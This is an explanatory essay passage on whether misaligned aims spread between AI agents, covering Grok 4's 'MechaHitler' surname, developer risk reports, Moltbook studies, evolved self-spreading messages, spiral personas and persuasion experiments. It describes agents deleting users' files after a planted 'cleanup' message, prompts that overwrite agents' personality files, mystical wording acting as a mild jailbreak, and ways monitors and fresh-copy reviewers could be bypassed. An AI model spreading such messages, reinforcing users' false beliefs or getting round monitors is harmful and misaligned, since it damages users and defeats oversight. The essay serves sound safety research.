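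A smaller incident a few days later fits the argument better. In a statement of 15 July, which Willison quotes on his weblog, xAI explained that its newly released model, Grok 4, had no surname and searched the web when asked for one. The search found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok 4 gave that as its answer. Text from an earlier AI system had reached a later one through the open web and changed what it wrote about itself.

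Even so, people did most to spread the name, because they had made it famous. Grok 4 also picked up a name rather than an aim, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that it tried to pass the name on. The incident therefore supports the premise that copies read each other's text, but not the premise that long-term aims make their own transmission more likely. To remedy the problem, xAI added a line to the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the line required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

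### Objections and replies

Mallen argues that saved files and web pages can carry an aim that a model picks up in one session into later ones, even though the model itself keeps nothing between sessions. Developers may also give future models other forms of persistent memory, or keep training them while they work. Deleting a file would then no longer be enough to remove the aim.

A second doubt is that current models are too poor at planning and concealment to spread an aim unnoticed. Mallen agrees, which is why he thinks the scenario is unlikely today. He expects models to overcome this limitation soon, because developers are working hard to make them more reliable over long tasks. The argument is therefore largely a forecast, and its urgency depends on how quickly those skills improve.

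Developers can also argue from their record that if earlier models never spread an aim, a slightly better model in similar conditions probably won't either. Mallen accepts this reasoning where past deployments resemble the next one, but he thinks rising capability weakens it. He also doubts that the record will stay clean, given the Grok episode, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt has sometimes seen milder versions of it in his own work with Claude. He isn't reassured that early attempts would probably come at bad moments and fail, because a copy with no good opportunity might not try, in which case the attempts that do occur would come at the dangerous moments.

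### What developers' risk reports say

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how misalignment might spread between copies of the model. A session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could come across information that makes the model misaligned. That session might then try to influence others by editing shared code, sending messages or asking users to post something. Anthropic argues that automated monitors or employees read the text in these channels, so somebody would probably notice if unusual material reached hundreds of copies over a few days. It adds that a first attempt would likely fail or produce behaviour that is easy to detect.

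Anthropic claims this protection only for attacks that take days and for damage that it can undo. It admits that the open internet is less monitored, and rates that risk as low partly because few outside customers could use Mythos Preview. It gives less weight than before to its good record with earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

Mallen largely agreed with this analysis but complained that it had no effect on the rest of the document. The overall assessment did not mention it, and none of the six routes to serious harm that Anthropic examined covered spread between running copies. The closest was a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company, but an aim can spread without one. He asked Anthropic to add spread as a separate route, and to assess whether a model's motives stay the same throughout a deployment instead of assuming that they do.

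Mallen described the Mythos document as the only one from any company to discuss the risk explicitly for a particular model. Anthropic had raised the subject earlier, in sections with almost the same heading in its February 2026 risk report and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 from the same month. Mallen found nothing on the risk in OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.1 or xAI's for Grok 4.1, although xAI had been through the MechaHitler episode. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control, but did not discuss the spread of misaligned aims between deployed models as a way it could happen.

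Anthropic published its next general risk report in August 2026. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's eight routes to harm, which still do not include spread between running copies. Two of the routes involve a model influencing its successors, through hidden flaws in code or through training data. According to the post, Anthropic considers it highly unlikely that a model would misbehave in deployment if nothing similar had appeared in training. This directly contradicts Mallen's first premise, at least for serious and pervasive misbehaviour. Anthropic has a weaker case for ruling out misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, according to the post, because rare behaviour leaves less evidence.

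Much of Anthropic's August report depends on the claim that current models can't act against their developer for long without detection. Anthropic became less confident that misaligned behaviour would be easy to spot after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The post calls the argument that the eight routes are sufficient unsatisfying, since it amounts to Anthropic having tried its best to think of others. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Such a case matters here because Anthropic's reassurance about spread assumes that someone is reading the channels.

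### Countermeasures

The model in this scenario was well behaved at the start, which is the defender's one advantage. Its developer can return it to that state and use a clean copy to look for problems. Most of the measures Mallen proposes build on this.

Developers could keep long-term memory in readable text, so that people and programs can inspect it. This may put them at a disadvantage if unreadable memory works better, and inspectors can still miss a meaning that the text carries. Developers could also divide the memory into several independent stores, so that fewer models would read a misaligned aim, or wipe it from time to time, so that the aim would have less time to spread. But each wipe would also discard the useful lessons that Herd expects employers to want.

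Developers could also repeat the alignment tests during deployment, using the memory as it has developed by then. This takes more work than testing once, and the people who know how to do it may already be busy with the next model. A developer could also ask the model itself whether its notes show signs of a spreading aim. That works best early, because a copy that agrees with the notes may not report them. Counting how often copies refer to each memory could reveal an unusually popular one without relying on any copy's judgement.

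Mallen also recommends having a fresh copy of the model, without the shared memory, check the other copies' actions. No note can have influenced this reviewer beforehand, but it may not understand an action whose purpose depends on months of earlier work, and running it costs extra. He thinks this measure, repeated testing and help from the model itself could together remove much of the risk with little loss of usefulness.

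Mallen offers no measurements to support that estimate, but his later post describes a test that could supply some. In standard tests of safeguards, a team of people acts as a model whose every action may be hostile. In his version, the team would control only a small share of the actions, perhaps chosen at random, and would try to cause a failure elsewhere in the system.

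## The case that the spread is weak and mostly driven by people

Mallen's argument depends on agents reading one another's writing and taking up the aims they find there. In late January 2026, a website called Moltbook gave tens of thousands of agents the chance to do this in public. Within days, agents on the site had announced a religion, published manifestos against humanity and claimed to be inventing a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling this "the very early stages of the singularity". Sceptics draw much of their evidence from researchers' later studies of the site's records.

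The sceptical view combines four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. People start and steer most of what looks like machine ideology. A model that writes a manifesto is playing a role set up by its context, and it stops when the context changes. Anyone who wants to fill a network with an idea can post it directly, so they don't need an idea that copies itself. Models refuse to spread harmful ideas just as they refuse other harmful requests.

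### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post and people may only watch. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, and vote, and the votes earn authors "karma". An agent registers with an API key, and linking the agent to a human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

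The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to other software. Each owner describes their agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw places in the system prompt. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site and with suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent then reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again.

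People can intervene at any stage. An owner can write an agent's personality or tell it to post something immediately. Li, citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that people could at first also post under any agent's name because the site had left its database open. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A WBUR commentary (2026) describes owners using groups of bots to make a topic look popular.

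De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's opening to 6 October 2026. Only about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

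### Who started the manifestos

Some of the most alarming material did not come from agents at all. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, traced several popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. For the posts that did exist, Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-driven ones by looking at when they posted. A heartbeat should produce evenly spaced posts, while a person prompts an agent at odd times. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation,

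CoV = s / m,

where m is the average gap between an agent's posts and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as influenced by people.

The data covered the site's first fourteen days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had written the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

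Li then found the earliest post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The site had closed for about 44 hours at the start of February because of the open database, and owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Li compared how common each theme was before and after the closure.

| Theme | Posting rhythm of first author | Share of posts before | Share of posts after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
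| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5 times |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9 times |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | not given | not given | 2.5 times |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2 times |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9 times |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6 times |

The religion was Crustafarianism, which took its symbols from crustaceans and moulting. Its founding post announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets, which Li thinks sounds like a joke written by a person. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes the first four themes to people and traces "my human" to a suggestion in SKILL.md that agents share something they had helped their human with.

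People were clearly involved, but Li's method can't measure how much. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability p, independently of what it did before, the CoV of its gaps is close to √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats therefore has a CoV of about 0.71 without any human influence, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to get below 0.5. A single long interruption can also raise the CoV. If an agent has nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours because of the shutdown, its CoV is about 1.45 unless the researcher leaves out the long gap.

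The method can also mistake a person's script for an autonomous agent, because a script can post advertisements at regular intervals. The agents that Li counted as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. A four-hour heartbeat allows six wake-ups a day, so many of these agents either posted more than once per wake-up or ran on a different schedule.

Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method but gives contradictory accounts of which agents returned first. Li reports that human-influenced agents did, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but elsewhere attributes a rise in autonomous activity to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did. The fall in each theme's popularity doesn't show where the theme came from either. "My human", which came from the site's instructions, fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. Some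 topics may have lost their novelty.

De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that the volume of posts makes it implausible that people controlled each one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because eight months of posts and comments come to fewer than six per day for each of the 17,000 owners Wiz counted. People probably chose many of the topics, in a personality file or a prompt, and models probably wrote most of the words.

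An idea that a person starts can still spread between AI agents without further human involvement. Cognizant's staff planted a joke scripture in TerraLingua, and agents kept adding to it for generations. To learn whether the same thing happened on Moltbook, researchers have to look at what followed the first posts.

### What happened after the first posts

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that got agents to pass them on. They began with about 1.4 million posts written up to 18 March 2026 and discarded the half that mentioned a cryptocurrency token spammers were promoting. A filter for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul" left about 35,000 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers looked for other posts that shared a link, an unusual name or a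 ten-word sequence with these attempts, or closely resembled them in content.

The most prominent attempt came from an agent called MizukiAI. It asked other agents to post in the submolt m/askmoltys, copy the whole invitation into all their future posts, and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted in sync wrote the great majority of the invitations. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did. The researchers concluded that the idea had spread one hop at most.

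Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a little while after that agent slowed down. The church also offered an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md with its gospel, but other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the command. The religion was famous outside Moltbook, so owners who took an interest in it may also have caused some of its spread.

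The researchers describe this as a rough analysis. Their filter picks up explicit requests to spread something, so it could have missed ideas that agents passed on in their own words without making one.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, instead traced shared wording across three weeks of records, covering 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions. They counted a cascade whenever the same phrase of two to five words appeared in posts by at least two agents. They found 10,323 cascades and classed 97% of them as memes or text, 317 as skills and six as behaviour. The low behaviour count is weak evidence that agents copied one another's words but not their conduct, because Yee and Koh classed each cascade by the submolt where its phrase first appeared, not by what any agent did next. Two agents can also use the same two-word phrase without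 either having read the other's posts.

Yee and Koh's results on repeated exposure are hard to interpret. In one statistical model, an agent becomes more likely to use a phrase the more often it sees it, though each exposure adds less, but in another, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They did not separate human-driven agents from autonomous ones, and the records do not include which language model each agent used. They also found 164 technical threads in which several agents worked on a problem together. Only 6.7% of these succeeded, and the quality was lower than in comparable threads with one agent, perhaps because the problems were harder.

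In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, a third team (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook mostly kept behaving as they had at the start and barely adapted to the agents they talked to. No agent stayed influential for long. The team attributes this partly to the lack of a shared social memory. That limits what we can learn from Moltbook about Mallen's scenario, where copies of one model write to a common store.

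De Marzo and colleagues are more worried, because a few posts and communities on Moltbook receive most of the attention. In standard models of epidemics on networks with such hubs, even a weakly contagious message can persist and reach everyone. But the message must have some chance of passing on at each contact, and the m/askmoltys invitation seems to have had almost none after its first hop. Ideas also had little opportunity to pass back and forth, since the longest chain of replies in threads with at least 25 comments was typically three comments.

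### Playing a part

Sceptics can explain why the ideas faded by repeating an objection readers raised about Hall's overworked agents, that a model only plays the role its context sets up. Training data include many stories about rebellious machines, secret codes and cults, and a website where machines talk while people watch resembles the opening of such a story. SKILL.md also suggests discussing the life of an agent, so a likely continuation is an agent that wonders whether it is conscious. On this view, a second agent that replies in the same spirit is continuing the scene, and an observer who counts it as a convert has mistaken role-play for belief. The ideas fade when the context changes, because the same model will write about a spreadsheet if it is given one.

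The phrase "my human" shows how strongly a setting can shape what agents write. It appeared in about one post in six before the shutdown, and the site's own instructions had used it. Similarly, when Papadopoulos and colleagues had models write self-spreading messages, the models tended to write about protocols, consciousness and signals, whatever the topic. These themes were about as common in first drafts as in messages that had survived many rounds of selection, so they came largely from what models associate with spreading ideas.

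Changing the context often ended the performance. In the laboratory, agents that had saved such a message in an ordinary file failed to pass it on 68% of the time when they next started up, compared with 23% for agents that had saved it in SOUL.md.

Role-play probably explains most of what appeared on Moltbook, but agents that are playing a role can still do harm. One of the laboratory messages told agents that a previous user had left a shared machine in a mess and that a clean workspace was the baseline. Agents deleted the files in the home directory and passed the message on, and the loss is the same whether they believed in tidiness or were playing a role.

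An agent that writes a role into SOUL.md also can't drop that role while the text remains there, because OpenClaw loads the file into every session. The Moltbook studies can't show how often such roles led to real damage, because they record what agents posted, not what they did on their owners' computers.

### Posting directly instead

Ideas that copy themselves are hard to make. Papadopoulos and colleagues needed many rounds of trial and selection to produce theirs, and the results often failed on other models. They point out that someone with a goal to promote on Moltbook might do better to flood the site with automated posts than to make such an idea, since any post there can reach any agent.

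Many people seem to have done this. Four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone produced 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in Li's initial sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li argues that one person controlled all four, but also notes that their comments were unusually varied, which counts against a single operator. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots flooded only 0.8% of posts over the full eight months, but that these posts held about half of all the comments the researchers had stored.

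Flooding can also look like ideology. Li found 118 identical posts with the text "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". A count of hostile slogans would include all of them, although their purpose was apparently to trade votes.

Flooding works only where an outsider can post. Inside a company, one agent might read email from customers, while only another agent two steps further in can change the payroll. An attacker who can't write to the payroll agent has to get the agents in between to pass the message along. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this to matter more as companies use more specialised agents. They add that, at present, an attacker who takes over one agent in a coding team can usually reach the machine the whole team shares, so the message doesn't need to spread further.

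An idea that copies itself would also be harder to remove. The four accounts' share of comments dropped to 0.5% after 5 February. If many agents had instead saved a message in their files, their owners might have to reset most of the agents at once, because any they missed could spread it to the rest again.

This claim is about attackers choosing the easiest method. Mallen's scenario has no attacker, although flooding might also be easier for a copy trying to spread its aim if nothing limits how much it can write to a shared memory.

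### Refusing harmful ideas

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, including those from other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that spreading a harmful idea essentially requires jailbreaking, or getting a model to act against its safety training. Progress against jailbreaks should therefore also slow the spread of such ideas. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a planted message from its own SOUL.md and warned the other agent about it.

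Some agents on Moltbook also pushed back. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study by Manik and Wang, who found that posts urging agents to act drew more replies warning against unsafe behaviour. This shows that agents challenged some risky instructions, but it doesn't prove that the agents who read the warnings refused to act.

Refusals depend on the model recognising the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted openly misaligned ideologies in the laboratory, but it deleted a user's files when a message described the deletion as cleaning up. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists talk of "liberation" among the methods researchers had seen on Moltbook for getting around agents' safety training. Models also differ in what they refuse, so on a network where owners choose their own models, an idea can survive among agents that accept it and keep reaching those that don't.

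Refusals protect even less against ideas that seem decent. The note in Mallen's example is a request for later copies to care about AI welfare, and training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't obviously make it reject this one.

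## The case that models converge because they are alike

Much of the talk about consciousness on Moltbook could be due to owners and site instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of the site without outside owners, called Clawstagram, and let six agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro use it at length. These agents also tended to write about consciousness, digital souls and continuity, in posts such as "The Tripartite Theory of Digital Soul".

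On the third view, models converge because developers train them on much the same text and turn them into assistants by similar methods. The models arrive at the same themes separately, so two that agree may never have influenced each other. Clawstagram can't show whether this view is right, because its agents could read one another's posts.

### Agreement without contact

Suppose two models have never read each other's writing, and each endorses a claim in 80% of its conversations. If we pick one conversation from each model at random, both endorse the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree in 68% of pairs. In general, two models that each endorse a claim with probability p agree with probability

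p² + (1 − p)²,

which is about 90% when p is 0.95.

Agreement above 68% doesn't prove contact either. Suppose one wording of the question makes both models endorse the claim every time, while another makes each endorse it 60% of the time, and researchers use each wording for half of the pairs. Each model still endorses the claim in 80% of conversations. But the two models agree in all of the pairs with the first wording and 52% of those with the second, for an average of 76%. The extra eight points come from both models in a pair getting the same wording. On Moltbook, shared instructions or a big news story could have the same effect.

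To detect influence, researchers need a control group of copies that have had no contact with the other model. If 80% of the control copies endorse a claim, and 90% of the copies that read the other model's essay do, the essay accounts for ten percentage points of that 90%. The control copies should read something too, such as an equally long essay on another subject, because a long text may shift a model's answers whatever its subject.

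Researchers should also choose at random which copies read which message. Agents on a social network may seek out posts on subjects they already favour. An agent's later posts would then resemble what it had read even if the reading had not changed the agent.

Records from real sites rarely include random assignment, but they do include timing. An agent can't have taken an idea from a post it hadn't yet read. An idea that spreads by contact should also start with a few agents and reach others gradually, whereas a change to the underlying model can affect thousands of unconnected users in the same week.

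### Where long conversations drift

Researchers can learn what a model tends to write about by letting two copies of it talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) use "attractor" to mean a stable set of behaviours that doesn't depend on the topic.

The best-known attractor appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When copies of Claude talked to each other, their conversations drifted towards the subject of consciousness and then into spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had seen no other state like it. In an exchange quoted in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, one copy wrote "Thus come, thus gone. Tathagata", using a title of the Buddha. In automated tests that gave the models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about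 13% of interactions still reached the state within 50 turns.

The LessWrong post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (February 2026) reports that different companies' models drift to different places, which makes the third view harder to defend. The researchers connected two copies of a model, told both "You are a helpful assistant", and opened with one of five vague invitations to discuss anything. Over 30 turns, copies of GPT-5.2 began designing systems and revising them version by version. Copies of Grok descended into what the researchers call word salad. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed their own self-awareness, and one remarked after a run of empty messages that "even the silence became a bit", but they got stuck less often.

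These habits were hard to suppress. When the researchers asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the conversation ended with both repeating "Grades are local." A system prompt that banned frameworks, code and numbered versions produced natural conversation at first, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. The copies stayed on climbing only when the researchers combined the ban with a set topic. Even then, they analysed a slipping foot much as GPT-5.2 usually analyses a faulty protocol.

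Later training seems to strongly affect where a model drifts. The researchers ran the same test on versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at different points in its training. At one point in supervised fine-tuning, every conversation ended up in word-for-word repetition. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and glowing squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am." The finished model had no single attractor. These versions all first learned from the same web text, so that text alone can't explain the differences between them.

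The evidence for each model is thin, usually five conversations. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* doubted that the Opus 4.5 copies had received the stated system prompt, because they seemed to know from the start that both were AI systems. Another commenter measured repetition by compressing the transcripts. Those from six pairs of different models shrank by a factor of three or four, while nearly all those from paired copies of one model shrank by a factor of nine or more. Longer transcripts usually compress better, so length may explain part of the gap. Apart from that, the result suggests that two copies of one model reinforce each other's habits more than two different models do.

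Different models can still develop an odd idea together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour named "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour, and then composed a "seed prompt" meant to bind any intelligence that read it. No one had asked them for a self-spreading message. Sonnet later pointed out that they were stuck in a loop, and Grok agreed to stop. Invented words like this help trace influence. Two models may well discuss consciousness independently, but a third model that wrote about synchroil would almost certainly have been exposed to the word somewhere.

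### Spiral personas

Chatbots also produced very similar themes in conversations with people. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She found users who said their chatbot had "awakened" as a named character. She calls these characters spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and she calls their loose set of quasi-religious ideas Spiralism. Nearly all the cases originated with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. She considers most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and got users to help create more personas.

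A user typically began by posting a manifesto in which the persona announced its awakening, and often went on to larger projects. Users published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files from which a user could restore a particular persona. They also posted appeals for AI rights and long treatises on Spiralism, many of them openly intended as training data for later models. Lopez says that such projects followed very consistently, while CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports them in about 30% of cases.

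Users copied the text from one model to another. They replied to one another with passages from their chatbots, so two personas could hold a conversation through their users. CivAI quotes a user who complained, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." Users also moved personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, often because the persona had suggested it. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, who had been through such an episode, condensed a persona into a short "personality sigil". The commenter reported that the sigil recreated the persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the role.

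Lopez leaves open how much the personas took their ideas from each other. Many used the word "ache" for their lack of memory between conversations, and she hopes to find out whether they arrived at it separately or picked it up from one another. But she thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were theirs alone.

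The timing also supports a common cause. Cases multiplied at the start of April 2025, days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and dropped noticeably in August, when the company temporarily retired the model. A product change reaches all users at once, while an idea passed from person to person usually takes longer to spread. But seeds were circulating too, and when Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5, about half produced a persona of the right kind. She would need to compare the seeds with equally mystical prompts that no persona had written to learn how much the seeds contributed. Because she looked for accounts that fit the pattern, she would also need a sample of ordinary ChatGPT users to find out how often such personas appear without a seed.

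A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* made something close to a controlled comparison. Two plain copies of GPT-4o talked about how schools should consult parents and teachers about AI. When a plain copy instead talked to a spiral persona named Fi, it adopted Fi's language, including the unusual brackets. These were isolated conversations, but they suggest that GPT-4o was easy to draw into Spiralism and didn't necessarily adopt it without prompting.

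Models can converge both because they are alike and because they influence each other. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. If seeds work the same way, very different seeds should bring out much the same persona in a given model. If the seeds carry the content themselves, the personas should differ as the seeds do. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, considers what the comparison with parasites predicts, including that seeds should get better at making people repost them. There is no reason to expect this if each model produces the same persona afresh.

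Other commenters traced the themes to older sources, including online horror fiction and the writings of earlier chatbots such as Microsoft's Sydney. If those chatbots' writings helped make later models alike, then the similarity used to explain the models' convergence is partly a result of influence between AI systems.

### Why self-spreading messages sound alike

The messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved through selection in the laboratory resemble the spiral personas' writing. Even a message about whales might describe its reader as an echo carrying ancient memories. Selection explains little of this resemblance, because the shared themes were about as common in first drafts.

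For comparison, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, which had written the bred messages, write ten fresh ones for each idea. They then repeated this with a reworded prompt that left out some hints, such as the file name SOUL.md and explicit mentions of memory loss. Claude judged which themes appeared in each message.

| Theme | Fresh, reworded prompt | Fresh, original prompt | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
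| Resonance, waves, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Fake technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Only talk of convergence changed much with selection, and it became rarer. When the researchers removed the hints from the prompt, the rate of consciousness themes fell from 96% to 53%. That category includes persistence, which is hard to avoid in a message about surviving memory loss. Other models wrote in the same style when given the task, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception. This is good evidence for the third view, because these models produced the themes without reading one another's messages.

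The themes may still help a message spread once it has been written. In the shared coding workspace, the researchers had a model rewrite the messages without the themes. They also tested rewrites that kept two of the themes, to measure how much rewriting alone reduces spread. Both kinds spread less well than the originals, but removing the themes usually reduced spread more, especially for messages with misaligned content.

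The results were more mixed when agents passed the messages along a chain of up to five hops. Ideological messages usually spread less well with the themes removed, but one promoting American dominance spread better. The researchers also bred new messages from scratch while forbidding the themes, and some of these spread well. Removing the themes made little overall difference to messages that only demanded an action. Without their mystical passages, a cryptocurrency advertisement spread much less on Gemini 3 Flash, but a message telling agents to install software spread better on Claude Haiku 4.5.

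Part of the effect may come from disguising the ideology. One original message about Chinese dominance referred to an "analytical substrate" and a flaw in the reader's training, while the stripped version said outright that China had the best model of government. An agent might reject the stripped version more often because its ideology is easier to see. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that the themes make harmful content more palatable and so act as a mild jailbreak.

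They also suggest that models associate these themes with spreading ideas, so the themes themselves prompt an agent to contact others. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 32B by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. To find the pattern, they recorded each model's activity under themed messages and under plain versions with the same belief and goal of spreading it, then took the average difference between the two. In both models, the pattern was close to those for characters such as an oracle and an echo, and far from the one for a student.

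The researchers then gave an agent a passion, such as books, and a single tool for messaging another agent, and asked, "What do you want to do?" Without steering, Gemma offered to compile a list of recommendations, but with steering it messaged an agent called Reader_7 about a novel. Both models sent messages substantially more often as the steering got stronger, until Gemma became incoherent.

The researchers acknowledge that the themed messages may have urged agents more strongly to spread the idea than the plain ones did. If so, the pattern would also include the urging, and steering would produce more messages even if the mystical language had no effect. They could avoid this confound by deriving the pattern from texts that use the themes but never mention spreading anything.

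### One text, many copies

When agents share a disposition, a single text can persuade all of them at once. Suppose one text in 50 can persuade a given model to do something harmful, and a company runs 1,000 agents. If the agents differed as much as 1,000 strangers, each text might persuade about 20 of them. If they all run on one model and respond identically, one text in 50 persuades all 1,000 and the rest persuade none, though the average is still 20. An attacker who tries 50 such texts has a 64% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and can search in private on another copy of the model.

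These numbers are invented, and real copies fall somewhere between the two extremes because their contexts differ and their replies are somewhat random. But a text that works on many copies doesn't have to pass from one to another. They could all read it on the same web page, and a monitor that checks only the messages between agents would miss it.

Similarity between models also weakens Mallen's proposal to have a fresh copy of the model check the others. The same text may persuade the fresh copy if it has to read it during the review. Using another company's model as the reviewer would probably help, though not always. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages bred to make Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out an action usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too.

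Developers should find a common disposition easier to detect than the rare aim in Mallen's argument. A drift that appears in 13% of test conversations will almost certainly appear at least once in a hundred, if the conversations are long enough. Developers can then retrain the model and correct every copy. The changes in OLMo suggest that more training can also produce a new attractor, so developers would need to repeat the long conversations after each round of training.

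## Whether reading an argument changes what a model says and does

Geng and colleagues tested whether arguments influence models by questioning the models before and after four activities: debating another model, interacting with one that was trying to persuade them, reading a book, and researching a book online.

### Debate and persuasion

The conversations paired models from different companies and used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 possibly harmful requests on which the two models disagreed at the start. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to gather in a square but none for their loudspeakers. One request is for a guide to giving public officials "tokens of appreciation" under an imaginary law that allows them. In a debate, each model defended its own side. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a single technique, such as giving facts,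 appealing to values or arousing empathy.

The researchers measured actions as well as answers. In the artists case, they told the model it was a city official and asked what it would decide, then had GPT-5-mini judge which side the reply favoured. This is closer to asking the model a second question than to observing what it does. The table gives the share of cases in which a model changed sides.

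| Model | Answer, after debate | Answer, after persuasion with facts | Action, after debate | Action, after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

The other four techniques changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 changed its answers more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often. The choice of technique made no detectable difference to either model's actions. Both models' answers changed within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

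Developers would probably welcome some of GPT-5's changes. Geng and colleagues explain that Claude often refused the harmful requests and then convinced the other model that they were harmful.

Chance also accounts for some of the changes. The researchers report no control in which they simply asked again without any conversation. If a model picks one side with probability p each time, two independent tries differ with probability

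2p(1 − p),

which is 9.5% when p is 0.95 and 32% when p is 0.8. Dilemmas that divide two models are likely to include close calls, where answers vary most. The formula never gives more than 50%, so GPT-5's 72.7% probably includes a good deal of real persuasion. Shifts of about 25% could be mostly noise.

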